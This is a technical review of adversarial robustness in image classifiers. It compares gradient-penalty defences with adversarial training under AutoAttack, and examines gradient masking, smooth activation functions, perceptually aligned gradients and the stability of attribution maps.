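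Finlay and Oberman describe adversarial training as only about 5 points more robust than gradient regularisation. At 8/255, that figure matches the network adversarially trained at 2/255, which was 4.8 points ahead. The network trained at 8/255, the budget used in the test, was 12.7 points ahead. With 1,000 images, an error rate near 50% has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so chance is very unlikely to explain the 12.7-point gap.

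The network trained at 2/255 also weakens the claim that the penalty is competitive. It had a lower error rate than the λ = 1 network on clean images and at both attack budgets, although the difference at 2/255 could be due to chance. The penalty's clear advantage over this network is speed.

Finlay and Oberman report a better result in the 2-norm. With a squared 2-norm penalty at λ = 1, the nearest adversarial example was on average 0.81 away, compared with 0.74 for adversarial training at 8/255. But the adversarially trained network was trained against infinity-norm attacks, and the penalised one misclassified 20.31% of clean images. At λ = 0.1, clean error fell to 8.03% and the average distance to 0.63. Adversarial training at 2/255 was slightly better on both measures, with a clean error of 6.17% and an average distance of 0.66.

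Evidence from randomised smoothing, which does not depend on finding a strong attack, supports the view that the penalty adds real robustness. This method classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the most common label. If that label wins by a large enough margin, no perturbation below a certain 2-norm can change the result. For perturbations of 2-norm 0.5, Finlay and Oberman could guarantee an error rate of at most 63% with the penalised network and 92% with the undefended one. Two methods designed for smoothing reached 57% and 43%. These guarantees apply to the vote, not to a single prediction.

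On ImageNet the penalty failed at the larger budget. Finlay and Oberman trained a ResNet-50 with a squared 2-norm penalty in about 33 hours on four consumer graphics cards. They counted an error only when the correct label was missing from the network's five highest-scoring classes:

| ImageNet network | Clean | 2/255 | 8/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Undefended | 6.94% | 90.21% | 98.94% |
| Penalty, λ = 0.1 | 7.66% | 70.56% | 97.53% |
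| Penalty, λ = 1 | 10.26% | 52.79% | 95.93% |

The improvement at 2/255 is large, but at 8/255 the network got only about 4% of images right even by this lenient standard. The average 2-norm distance to an adversarial example rose from 0.55 to 1.75. A perturbation of length 1.75, spread evenly over a typical 224 by 224 pixel image, changes each colour value by just over 1/255. The attacks found adversarial examples easily, so the network was not robust enough. Finlay and Oberman did not have the computing time to train an ImageNet network with multi-step adversarial training, so we don't know how much better such a network would have done.

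### How AutoAttack works

By 2020, researchers were still choosing the attacks for their own defences, along with the step sizes and the number of restarts. A poor choice makes a defence look stronger than it is. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, therefore fixed all the settings in advance and combined four attacks under the name AutoAttack:

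- **APGD on cross-entropy** is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size.
- **APGD on a ratio of logits** uses the same search with a different loss and aims in turn at the nine most likely wrong classes.
- **FAB** looks for the smallest perturbation that crosses a decision boundary, again for nine wrong classes.
- **Square Attack** tries random square-shaped changes and keeps those that help. It uses up to 5,000 queries to the network and no gradients.

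An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail on it.

APGD starts with a step size of 2ε, which is 16/255 for the usual CIFAR-10 budget, so that it can explore widely. It takes 100 steps and checks its progress at set points, the first after 22 steps. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the search has stalled, it halves the step size and returns to the best point so far.

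The change of loss deals with saturation. In place of cross-entropy, Croce and Hein use

−(z_c − largest other logit) / (z₁ − z₃)

where z_c is the logit of the correct class, and z₁ and z₃ are the largest and third-largest logits. For logits of 5, 3 and 1, with the first class correct, the loss is −2/4 = −0.5. It reaches zero when the correct class ties with another. Multiplying all the logits by 100 leaves the value at −0.5, whereas the cross-entropy gradient would round to exactly zero in 32-bit arithmetic.

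In Croce and Hein's tests on 43 networks, changing the attack's loss lowered accuracy more than changing its step-size rule. The best standard version of PGD with cross-entropy left an average accuracy of 54.84%. The new step-size rule alone lowered this to 54.00%, the new loss alone to 50.47%, and both together to 48.53%.

AutoAttack reduced accuracy below the originally reported figure for all but one of 49 networks with deterministic defences. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 networks and 30 points for eight. Ordinary PGD can still overestimate robustness. For one recent one-step training method, *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports 51.31% accuracy under 50-step PGD and 42.43% under AutoAttack.

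### Re-testing CURE, LLR and a related defence

Croce and Hein's tables include CURE and LLR but no network with a plain penalty on the size of the loss gradient, so Finlay and Oberman's four-attack test remains the best evidence for that method.

Another defence trains the appearance of the input gradient instead of its size. Robust networks often have input gradients that look a little like the image itself, and *Jacobian Adversarially Regularized Networks for Robustness* (2019) tries to produce robustness by training for this resemblance. A small adaptor converts the classifier's input gradients to the format of an image, and a second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish them from real images. The classifier learns to produce gradients that the discriminator mistakes for real images.

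For contrast, the last row of the table shows a defence unrelated to gradient penalties. That defence keeps only the largest values in each layer, which makes the network's output jump as the image changes. All figures are accuracies on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255, or 0.031 for the last row.

| Defence | Originally reported | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, logit ratio | FAB | Square | All four |
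| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLR, WideResNet-40-8 | 52.81% | 55.70% | 52.85% | 53.28% | 60.01% | 52.84% |
| PGD training, WideResNet-34-10 | 47.04% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
| CURE, WideResNet-28-10 | 41.4% | 41.72% | 38.50% | 38.97% | 47.69% | 38.50% |
| CURE, ResNet-18 | 36.3% | 36.65% | 33.70% | 34.08% | 43.46% | 33.70% |
| Image-like gradients | 15.5% | 2.06% | 0.53% | 58.13% | 71.43% | 0.26% |
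| Largest values only | 52.4% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |

CURE lost 2.9 points on the larger network and 2.6 on the smaller one, about the same as PGD training. Square Attack, which does not use gradients, was also much weaker than the gradient-based attacks on both CURE networks. These results show no sign of gradient masking. CURE provides real robustness, but less than adversarial training does.

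LLR was the only exception to the general drop. Qin and colleagues had already tested it with an attack of 180 restarts of 200 steps each, which takes far more computation than AutoAttack. LLR's lead over PGD training in the table is misleading, because the networks differ and adversarial training had improved since Mądry and colleagues' work. Croce and Hein measured 53.42% for a larger network that Rice, Wong and Kolter had trained adversarially, and 53.08% for TRADES at 0.031. LLR was therefore about as robust as good adversarial training, and more robust than any other regularisation method in the table.

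The defence with image-like gradients had almost no robustness. Gradient masking was probably not the cause, since a standard gradient attack on cross-entropy was enough to reduce accuracy to 2.06%. Either the original test was too weak, or the network that Croce and Hein retrained with the published code was less robust than the original. A gradient that looks like an image can still be large enough for an attacker to exploit.

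The last defence is a clear case of gradient masking, because Square Attack, which uses no gradients, lowered accuracy more than any gradient-based attack did. With more queries and restarts, Square Attack alone lowered accuracy from 20.44% to 8.0%. The last two rows also show why AutoAttack needs different kinds of attack. If tested only with FAB and Square Attack, the image-like gradients would have looked like an excellent defence, and FAB found no adversarial examples for the defence in the last row.

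### A smoothness penalty that collapsed

The largest fall in accuracy for a smoothness penalty was in a 2020 defence by Charles Jin and Martin Rinard. In the first version of their paper, they reported that a ResNet-18 had 71.22% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against perturbations of up to 8/255. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 1.35%, according to Ecosyste.ms' *AutoAttack* page, a copy of the documentation that Croce and Hein published with their code.

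The original claim should have raised doubts, because it put a small network with 90.84% clean accuracy more than 5 points ahead of the best network on the same list in accuracy under attack. That network, a far larger WideResNet that also used additional training data, kept 65.88%.

Jin and Rinard's method penalises differences between a network's outputs at nearby inputs. Natural images are usually far apart, so in practice the penalty compares slightly altered versions of the same image. This makes it closely related to the noise and finite-difference penalties. It adds about as much computation as two forward passes and does not search for the worst perturbation.

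Masking is the most likely explanation for the collapse, because adversarial examples existed for nearly every image and the original attack failed to find most of them. A badly tuned original attack could also have contributed, since the documentation does not specify which of the four attacks succeeded.

The revised version of Jin and Rinard's *Manifold Regularization for Locally Stable Deep Neural Networks* (2020) reports much lower figures. Accuracy is 40% under a version of PGD adapted to the defence, and for 21% of test images they can prove that no perturbation within 8/255 changes a correct prediction. The idea therefore had some value, and the 40% is close to what CURE and Finlay and Oberman's penalty achieved under weaker or comparable tests.

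### The best defences in 2026

Croce and Hein's list grew into RobustBench, a public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack as its standard test. Researchers might design defences that resist AutoAttack in particular, so RobustBench also accepts results from attacks adapted to a single defence, and shows the lowest known accuracy for each model. According to the copy of its documentation on Ecosyste.ms, it only accepts models that generally have nonzero input gradients, make deterministic predictions and do not run an optimisation for each prediction. These rules exclude many defences that mainly obstruct gradient-based attacks.

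Bunzel compared the leaderboard's models in July 2026. The leaders on both datasets use MeanSparse, a method from 2024 that takes an adversarially trained network and suppresses small variations in its internal features:

| Dataset and budget | Most robust model | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | Average of all models under AutoAttack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.6% | 75.28% | 53.44% |
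| ImageNet, 4/255 | Swin-L, a transformer | 78.80% | 62.12% | 46.69% |

CURE's 38.50% is far below even the average for CIFAR-10, but much of the progress since 2019 has come from larger networks and more training data. Adversarial training also lowers clean accuracy, which the table does not show. Bunzel's CIFAR-10 models average 7.6 points below ordinary networks of the same or a similar design, and the ImageNet models average 8.5 points below. Finlay and Oberman's stronger CIFAR-10 penalty lowered clean accuracy by 4.7 points.

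A fairer comparison for CURE is with cheap methods on the same architecture. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* gives AutoAttack results for several forms of one-step training on a WideResNet-28-10, the larger of the two networks that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used:

| Training | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack, 8/255 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CURE | 83.11% | 38.50% |
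| FGSM | 84.89% | 0.00% |
| FGSM with random starts | 80.14% | 35.77% |
| N-FGSM | 74.73% | 41.65% |
| FGSM with an adjusted norm | 79.81% | 42.43% |

By this measure CURE does well. It is 4 points less robust than the best one-step method but 3 points more accurate on clean images. However, differences in training may hide a larger gap in robustness. Croce and Hein measured 43.21% robust accuracy for a ResNet-18 that Wong and colleagues had trained using FGSM with random starts, compared with 33.70% for CURE's ResNet-18. Wong and colleagues' network was also more robust than the much larger WideResNet trained with the same basic method.

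One-step training has since moved further ahead. Pan's 2026 method, which resets the weights when robustness drops, reaches 50.45% with a ResNet-18. In Pan's tests, FAB and Square Attack found nothing that the two versions of APGD had missed, so this higher figure shows no sign of masking either.

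## Why did the same penalty work much better on recent vision models?

In Finlay and Oberman's ImageNet tests, a ResNet-50 trained with a gradient penalty had the correct label among its top five predictions for only 47% of images after attacks of 2/255. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, trained a newer network with a similar penalty. Its top prediction was correct for 66% of images at 2/255, even under AutoAttack. They attribute most of the improvement to the network's activation function, the nonlinear function each unit applies to its input.

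### A plain penalty on a Swin Transformer

Their network was Swin-B, the base-sized Swin Transformer, which divides an image into patches and uses attention to combine information across them. They started from a network that was already accurate on ImageNet and trained it for another 100 epochs, on clean images only, to minimise

0.8·L(x) + 1.2·(ε/0.225)·‖g‖₁

with ε = 4/255. Pixel values enter the network divided by their standard deviation, about 0.225, so ε/0.225 is the attacker's budget in the network's own units. The 1-norm is the right measure for an infinity-norm attacker, and double backpropagation supplies the weight update. Relative to the clean loss, the penalty weighs 1.5 times as much as Lyu and colleagues' derivation prescribes for this budget, so it corresponds to an attack of 6/255.

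For comparison, they trained the same starting network adversarially with three PGD steps at 4/255, using a recipe by Liu and colleagues that was then the state of the art on ImageNet. The last three columns give accuracy under AutoAttack:

| Training | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 84.19% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% |
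| Adversarial training | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% |

At a perturbation budget of 4/255, the penalty gives 92% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training. At 1/255 the two methods are almost level, but the adversarially trained network was trained for a budget four times as large. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues acknowledge that adversarial training at a smaller budget might have widened the gap.

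Training with the penalty takes 1.85 seconds per batch, 63% of the 2.94 seconds that adversarial training takes. Adversarial training runs eight passes through the network for each batch, two for each attack step and two for the weight update, while the penalty needs five. Ordinary training needs two passes and takes 0.75 seconds, so training with the penalty takes about 2.5 times as long.

A stronger penalty makes the network slightly more robust and less accurate. With a weight of 1.4 on the penalty and 0.6 on the clean loss, accuracy under AutoAttack rose to 52.48%, the best result of any weight tried, and clean accuracy fell to about 76.3%. The adversarially trained network does better than this on both measures.

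The penalty also did well on CIFAR-10. With it, a version of ResNet-18 had 39.60% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 and 77.74% on clean images, compared with 42.05% and 69.81% for adversarial training. But this adversarial training was weak, since Wong and colleagues' one-step training had already done slightly better on a ResNet-18. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues don't specify which activation function they used in this experiment, so we can't tell from it whether smoothness matters on CIFAR-10.

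### Larger budgets and checks for masking

AutoAttack is slow, so they used 100-step PGD to test closely spaced budgets up to 32/255. The accuracy gap between the penalised and adversarially trained networks grew with the budget but stayed below 10 percentage points. For budgets under 12/255, the penalised network kept at least about 10% accuracy, a hundred times the chance level for a thousand classes. At larger budgets, its accuracy fell smoothly towards zero, as expected when nothing obstructs the attack.

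Other checks also gave no sign of gradient masking:

- PGD with 100 steps left 54% accuracy when it used the penalised network's own gradients and 63.59% when it used those of the adversarially trained network, so the white-box attack was stronger.
- Doubling the number of steps in AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks fooled the network on only another 0.02% of images.
- Adding two more attacks, one of them with a different loss, fooled it on another 0.08%.
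- A version of PGD that followed the gradient itself instead of its sign was weaker, leaving 65% accuracy, as expected under an infinity-norm budget.

The penalty also avoided the collapse that affects one-step adversarial training. When Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained Swin-B on FGSM examples with random starts, the network lost its robustness after epoch 43. By epoch 57 it had 52% accuracy under FGSM and 9.78% under PGD. Just before the collapse, it was 0.8 points less robust than the penalised network.

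A gradient penalty acts only at the training images, so it could have left the loss steep nearby. To check, they measured the loss around clean ImageNet validation images. In the table, curvature is the largest absolute eigenvalue of the input Hessian, and linearity error is how far the loss departs from a straight line between two random points within the budget. All figures are averages, and the values vary enormously between images.

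| Training | 2-norm of the gradient | Curvature | Linearity error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 28.7 | about 1,000,000 | 0.0036 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.000019 |
| Adversarial training | 0.31 | 0.75 | 0.000008 |

The penalty reduced curvature about as much as adversarial training did, although its formula contains no curvature term. The penalised and adversarially trained networks are nearly indistinguishable at clean images, but the gradient and curvature rise faster in the penalised network along the path of an attack. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues suggest that the penalised network has overfitted to clean images, which would also explain why its disadvantage grows with the attack budget.

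Penalising the gradient at other points helped a little. When they added random noise to the images and continued training for ten epochs, accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 51.66% to 52.04%. They also applied the penalty to the adversarially trained network at PGD examples for one epoch, which gave 56.49%, slightly better than adversarial training alone. However, this requires the attack that the penalty was supposed to replace.

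The two robust networks also differ on images they misclassify without any attack. The adversarially trained network nearly always has a large gradient on these images, while the penalised network often has a small one. Flattening the loss around a wrong answer does not improve robust accuracy, so some of the penalty's effect may be wasted.

### Swapping the activation function

Most older image networks use the ReLU activation function, which leaves positive inputs unchanged and returns zero for all others, so its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. Swin Transformers use GeLU, which multiplies the input by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below it, so its slope changes gradually. SiLU, another smooth alternative, multiplies the input by the logistic function of that input.

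To isolate the effect of the activation function, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues replaced every ReLU in a trained ResNet-50 with GeLU or SiLU. This reduced accuracy to 0%, so they fine-tuned the network for three epochs, and did the same with an unchanged ReLU version. They then trained copies of each network for 50 epochs with either the penalty or three-step adversarial training:

| Training | Activation | Clean | AutoAttack, 4/255 |
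| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient penalty | ReLU | 16.94% | 6.82% |
| Gradient penalty | GeLU | 60.34% | 30.00% |
| Gradient penalty | SiLU | 61.84% | 30.58% |
| Adversarial training | ReLU | 59.46% | 31.60% |
| Adversarial training | GeLU | 59.34% | 32.64% |
| Adversarial training | SiLU | 60.58% | 33.40% |

Switching from ReLU to GeLU raised robust accuracy by 23 points under the penalty and by 1 point under adversarial training. Under the penalty, the ReLU network's clean accuracy fell sharply during training and ended at 16.94%, while its robust accuracy barely rose. Adversarial training produced a ReLU network of the same size with 31.60% robust accuracy, so such a network can be robust, but training with the penalty did not produce one.

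The penalty works well even without a transformer. With GeLU, the penalised ResNet-50 comes within 2.6 points of adversarial training, a smaller gap than Swin-B's 4.5 points. The activation function therefore explains why the penalty now competes with adversarial training. The transformer raises robust accuracy by more than 20 points under either method, so the architecture explains much of the higher accuracy.

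The experiment tests ReLU only with this recipe and a strong penalty. A weaker penalty might have trained stably and given some robustness, as it did in several earlier studies.

### Why kinks spoil the training signal

An earlier section noted that ReLU simplifies double backpropagation because its slopes almost never change when a weight changes slightly. This is also why the penalty trains ReLU networks badly. Suppose a unit receives s = x + b and adds 10·φ(s) to a score, where x is a pixel with value 1, b is a bias and φ is the activation function. At b = −1.05, the unit's input is just below zero. The table compares ReLU with a smooth version, log(1 + e^(10s))/10, known as softplus:

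| b | ReLU: slope of the score | ReLU: change in slope per unit of b | Softplus: slope of the score | Softplus: change in slope per unit of b |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −1.05 | 0 | 0 | 3.8 | 23.5 |
| −0.95 | 10 | 0 | 6.2 | 23.5 |

Raising b by 0.1 switches the ReLU on and increases the slope from 0 to 10. But the slope's derivative with respect to b is zero before and after the switch, so double backpropagation produces no gradient for b that would predict the increase or help reverse it. For softplus, the derivative predicts a rise of 2.35, close to the actual rise of 2.45.

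In a full ReLU network, the penalty still produces an update, because the input gradient also depends on the weights of active units and on the prediction error. But the update doesn't account for which units are about to switch on or off. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues note that gradient descent in general relies on a first-order approximation of the objective, which may not hold when the penalty jumps. Adversarial training avoids this problem because it minimises the loss itself, which changes slope at a kink but does not jump.

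Smooth activations were not enough, because the penalty still failed on smooth networks when the learning rate was too high or the optimiser did not adapt its steps to the size of the gradients. The input gradient shrinks greatly during training. In two public Swin-B networks, its average 1-norm was 3,892 after ordinary training and 37 after adversarial training. With plain gradient descent, a learning rate that suits the end of training can cause destructive steps at the start. The optimiser in these experiments, AdamW, limits the size of early steps by dividing each weight's update by a running measure of its recent gradients.

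For Swin-B, they also halved the peak learning rate in Liu and colleagues' recipe, started training at a rate of 0.00001 and gradually increased the penalty's weight over the first five epochs. They suggest that less suitable optimisers and learning rates may have contributed to the poor results in earlier work, but they did not rerun those experiments.

### Smooth activations in adversarial training

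Four years earlier, a smoother activation had made a much larger difference to adversarial training. In *Smooth Adversarial Training*, Xie, Tan and colleagues (2020) trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with one-step attacks of 4/255 and tested them with 200-step PGD. Replacing ReLU with SiLU raised robust accuracy from 33.0% to 42.3% and clean accuracy from 68.8% to 69.7%.

To test where smoothness helps, they also trained networks that used ReLU to make predictions but the slope of softplus to compute gradients. Using the smoother gradients only for the attack raised robust accuracy by 1.5 points and lowered clean accuracy by 0.5, the usual result of training on harder examples. Using them only for the weight update raised robust accuracy by 2.8 points and clean accuracy by 0.6. Using them for both gave 36.9% robust accuracy. Smoothness therefore helped more in the weight update, which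 is also where kinks cause problems for the gradient penalty.

Another comparison used ELU, an activation that is smooth only when its parameter is 1. Robust accuracy fell by 7.9 points when the parameter was raised to 2, which introduces a kink. With a variant that stays smooth at every setting, the drop was only 0.5 points.

Switching to SiLU gained 9.3 points in Xie and colleagues' experiment, but only 1.8 when Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues made the same replacement in adversarial training. They used three attack steps instead of one, started from a trained network and tested with AutoAttack, and any of these differences could have reduced the gain. Their finding that the activation matters more than 20 times as much for the penalty as for adversarial training therefore depends on the training setup. With Xie and colleagues' gain as the baseline, the ratio is about 2.5.

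Smoothness does not always help, either. When Xie and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and tested it with AutoAttack, softplus raised robust accuracy by 2.3 points and GeLU by 0.7, but SiLU and ELU lowered it significantly.

Singla, Singla and colleagues (2021), in *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, argue that the size of the change in slope matters more than its smoothness. For a network with one hidden layer, the input Hessian of the score is

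Σ over units i of v_i · φ″(w_i·x) · w_i w_iᵀ

where w_i holds the weights into unit i, v_i is the weight out of it and φ″ is the second derivative of the activation. For the same weights, a less curved activation therefore gives lower input curvature.

A ReLU ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with ten-step PGD finished with 82.46% robust accuracy on the training images and 49.25% on the test images. With SiLU, the figures were 56.15% and 48.91%, a much smaller gap. Leaky ReLU still has a kink at zero, but its slope for negative inputs is k instead of 0. With k = 0.5, the gap was only 4.0 points. LiSHT, which is smooth but strongly curved, had a gap of 45.1 points, larger than ReLU's.

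Lower curvature mainly reduced overfitting. At the checkpoint with the best validation result, ReLU reached 51.06% and the less curved SiLU reached 49.41%, so lower curvature did not improve the best result. Leaky ReLU would be a useful test for the gradient penalty because its derivative has a smaller jump than ReLU's. If the jump itself prevents training, leaky ReLU should help only partly, while a smooth activation should help even if it is fairly curved.

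Training can also adjust the curvature of an activation function. The softplus log(1 + e^(βs))/β has a maximum second derivative of β/4, so a small β makes it nearly linear. But its value at zero is log(2)/β, which grows without limit as β shrinks, and stacking layers makes this worse. *Efficiently Training Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (2022) solves this with a centred softplus, which adds a normalising term so that training can lower β without making the outputs extremely large.

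### Why did finite differences work with ReLU?

On CIFAR-10, Finlay and Oberman's finite-difference penalty cut the average gradient norm of ReLU networks by almost nine tenths, while double backpropagation with the same λ cut it by only a tenth.

A likely explanation, though still a conjecture, is that the finite step smooths the kinks. For a single unit, the average slope over a distance h is

(φ(s + h) − φ(s)) / h

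For ReLU, the average slope rises steadily from 0 to 1 as s goes from −h to 0. It equals the slope of a smoother unit whose output is the ReLU's output averaged over a distance h. In the example above, with h = 0.1 and b = −1.05, the average slope of the score is 5 instead of 0. It also changes with b, so the penalty can now affect a unit that is about to switch on.

If this is right, a smooth activation and a finite step fix the same problem in different ways, and combining them should add little. The explanation would also fit CURE, which compares gradients at two points and was used to train ResNets successfully. But these studies also used different penalties, penalty strengths and optimisers, so only a controlled comparison could confirm it.

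### Gradients that follow the edges of an image

Researchers call the image-like input gradients of robust networks "perceptually aligned gradients". Kaur, Cohen and Lipton also found them in networks built for randomised smoothing (*Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, 2019), so adversarial training is not the only method that produces them. The reverse question is whether training a network to have such gradients makes it robust.

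Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues tested this with image edges, the places where brightness or colour changes sharply. They first measured the correlation between the logarithm of the loss gradient's size at each pixel and the logarithm of the edge strength there. The correlation was −0.44 for the ordinary Swin-B, so that network is most sensitive in the flat parts of an image. It was +0.57 for both the penalised and the adversarially trained versions.

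They then trained a network to align its gradients with the edges in each image, without penalising the size of the gradients. For each image, they picked a class at random, favouring classes to which the network assigned higher probability, and maximised the cosine similarity between the gradient of that class's logit and a map of the image's edges. The resulting network had 76.80% clean accuracy and 35.02% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, about 62% of the robust accuracy that adversarial training achieves.

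Two variants failed. Aligning the loss gradient with the edges made no progress in 27 epochs. Aligning the absolute value of the class gradient produced image-like maps, but the gradient's sign flipped rapidly between neighbouring pixels and the network was not robust.

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues conclude that perceptual similarity directly causes robustness. But a first-order attack raises the loss by ε‖g‖₁, whichever way g points, so a network with aligned gradients still needs them to be small relative to the gaps between its logits. The alignment must therefore have helped indirectly. One possible reason, also a conjecture, is that the target is the same edge map for every class. If the gradients of two logits are parallel and similar in size, an attack that raises one logit also raises the other, and the gap between them hardly changes.

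Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, used a different target for each class. In the simplest version, the gradient of the "horse" logit should point from the current image towards a particular picture of a horse, or the average of all horse pictures. Their best version took its targets from a diffusion model, a type of image generator. The target for "horse" was the direction in which the diffusion model would change a slightly noisy image to look like a horse, minus the direction in which it would change the same image if given no class.

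On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 trained with these targets kept 55.39% accuracy under AutoAttack with a 2-norm budget of 0.5, close to the 60.82% for adversarial training in that norm. At 8/255 in the infinity-norm, it kept 23.97%, compared with 37.59% for infinity-norm adversarial training and between 7.51% and 13.50% for the simpler targets. Ganz and colleagues suspect that the 2-norm results are better because cosine similarity is based on the 2-norm.

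Alignment did much better than adversarial training on STL, a dataset with only 5,000 training images. With an infinity-norm budget of 4/255, its accuracy was 43.53%, compared with 28.30% for adversarial training. This fits the finding that adversarial training needs a lot of data. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, alignment reached only 5.50% infinity-norm accuracy, so the edge result on full ImageNet is a considerable improvement, although the architectures also differ. Aligned gradients can also supplement adversarial training: adding them to TRADES on a WideResNet raised accuracy at 8/255 from 43.54% to 45.78%.

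### DeepDefense and the choice of attack

The penalty in *DeepDefense* (Lin, Yeap and Kiringa, 2025) aligns the loss gradient with the input image and, in deeper layers, with the features that the network has computed. Lin, Yeap and Kiringa argue that harmful perturbations are mostly perpendicular to the image, and that a perpendicular change has no first-order effect on the loss if the gradient is parallel to the image. But an infinity-norm attacker can choose a change that isn't perpendicular. If the gradient g is parallel to the image x, FGSM moves every pixel by ε according to the sign of x and still raises the loss by ε‖g‖₁ to first order.

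The results on a small CIFAR-10 network depend heavily on the attack:

| Attack | Undefended | Adversarial training | DeepDefense |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FGSM | 27.42% | 53.17% | 77.86% |
| PGD | 8.28% | 24.62% | 74.57% |
| Square Attack | 8.13% | 27.90% | 57.25% |
| APGD | 0.12% | 42.52% | 57.82% |
| APGD aimed at chosen wrong classes | 0.00% | 28.04% | 19.35% |

DeepDefense is far ahead under PGD but falls behind adversarial training under the last attack, so the first four rows overstate its robustness. Lin and colleagues also report about 86% accuracy for DeepDefense under AutoAttack, but something must have gone wrong in that test, because they report almost the same figure for the undefended network, which one of AutoAttack's own components reduced to 0.12%. The percentages cover only images that all the compared networks classified correctly before the attacks, so they are not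 comparable with ordinary robust accuracy.

The alignment also generalised poorly. In the first layer, the average cosine similarity was above 0.9 on the training images but 0.54 on the test images. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues had similarly found that small gradients do not carry over to new images.

### Making explanations stable

People also use input gradients to explain a network's decisions, by making an attribution map that highlights the pixels that most affected the output. An attacker may want to change this map without changing the prediction. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026) searched for small perturbations that rotate the map as far as possible while keeping the class probabilities similar. Their sensitivity score is close to 0 for a stable map and can reach about 2 for a map that an attacker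 can reverse.

One method they tested is a squared 2-norm penalty on the gradient of the correct label's log-probability, which is the same as double backpropagation. Another adds no penalty and trains with a learning rate close to the highest that is stable. Earlier work had found that large learning rates favour solutions where the loss changes slowly as the weights change. Mehrpanah and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions near the end of training, this also lowers curvature with respect to the input.

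They compared the methods on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet:

| Training | ResNet-50 accuracy | ResNet-50 sensitivity | Vision transformer accuracy | Vision transformer sensitivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 77% | 0.61 | 67% | 0.11 |
| Gradient penalty | 84% | 0.11 | 74% | 0.08 |
| Adversarial training | 78% | 0.21 | 68% | 0.08 |
| High learning rate | 83% | 0.10 | 73% | 0.07 |

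The high learning rate stabilised the maps about as well as the penalty did, with roughly a quarter of the training compute. The transformer became unstable when every layer used the high rate, so its final layer used a rate ten times lower. Replacing ReLU with a smoother activation before training also lowered the ResNet-50's sensitivity to 0.10, with 75% accuracy. Replacing it after training lowered sensitivity to 0.00, but accuracy fell to 10%, the level of random guessing.

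The sensitivity score does not measure whether any of these networks would resist an attack on its predictions. The search is designed to avoid perturbations that change the class probabilities much, which are the ones AutoAttack looks for.
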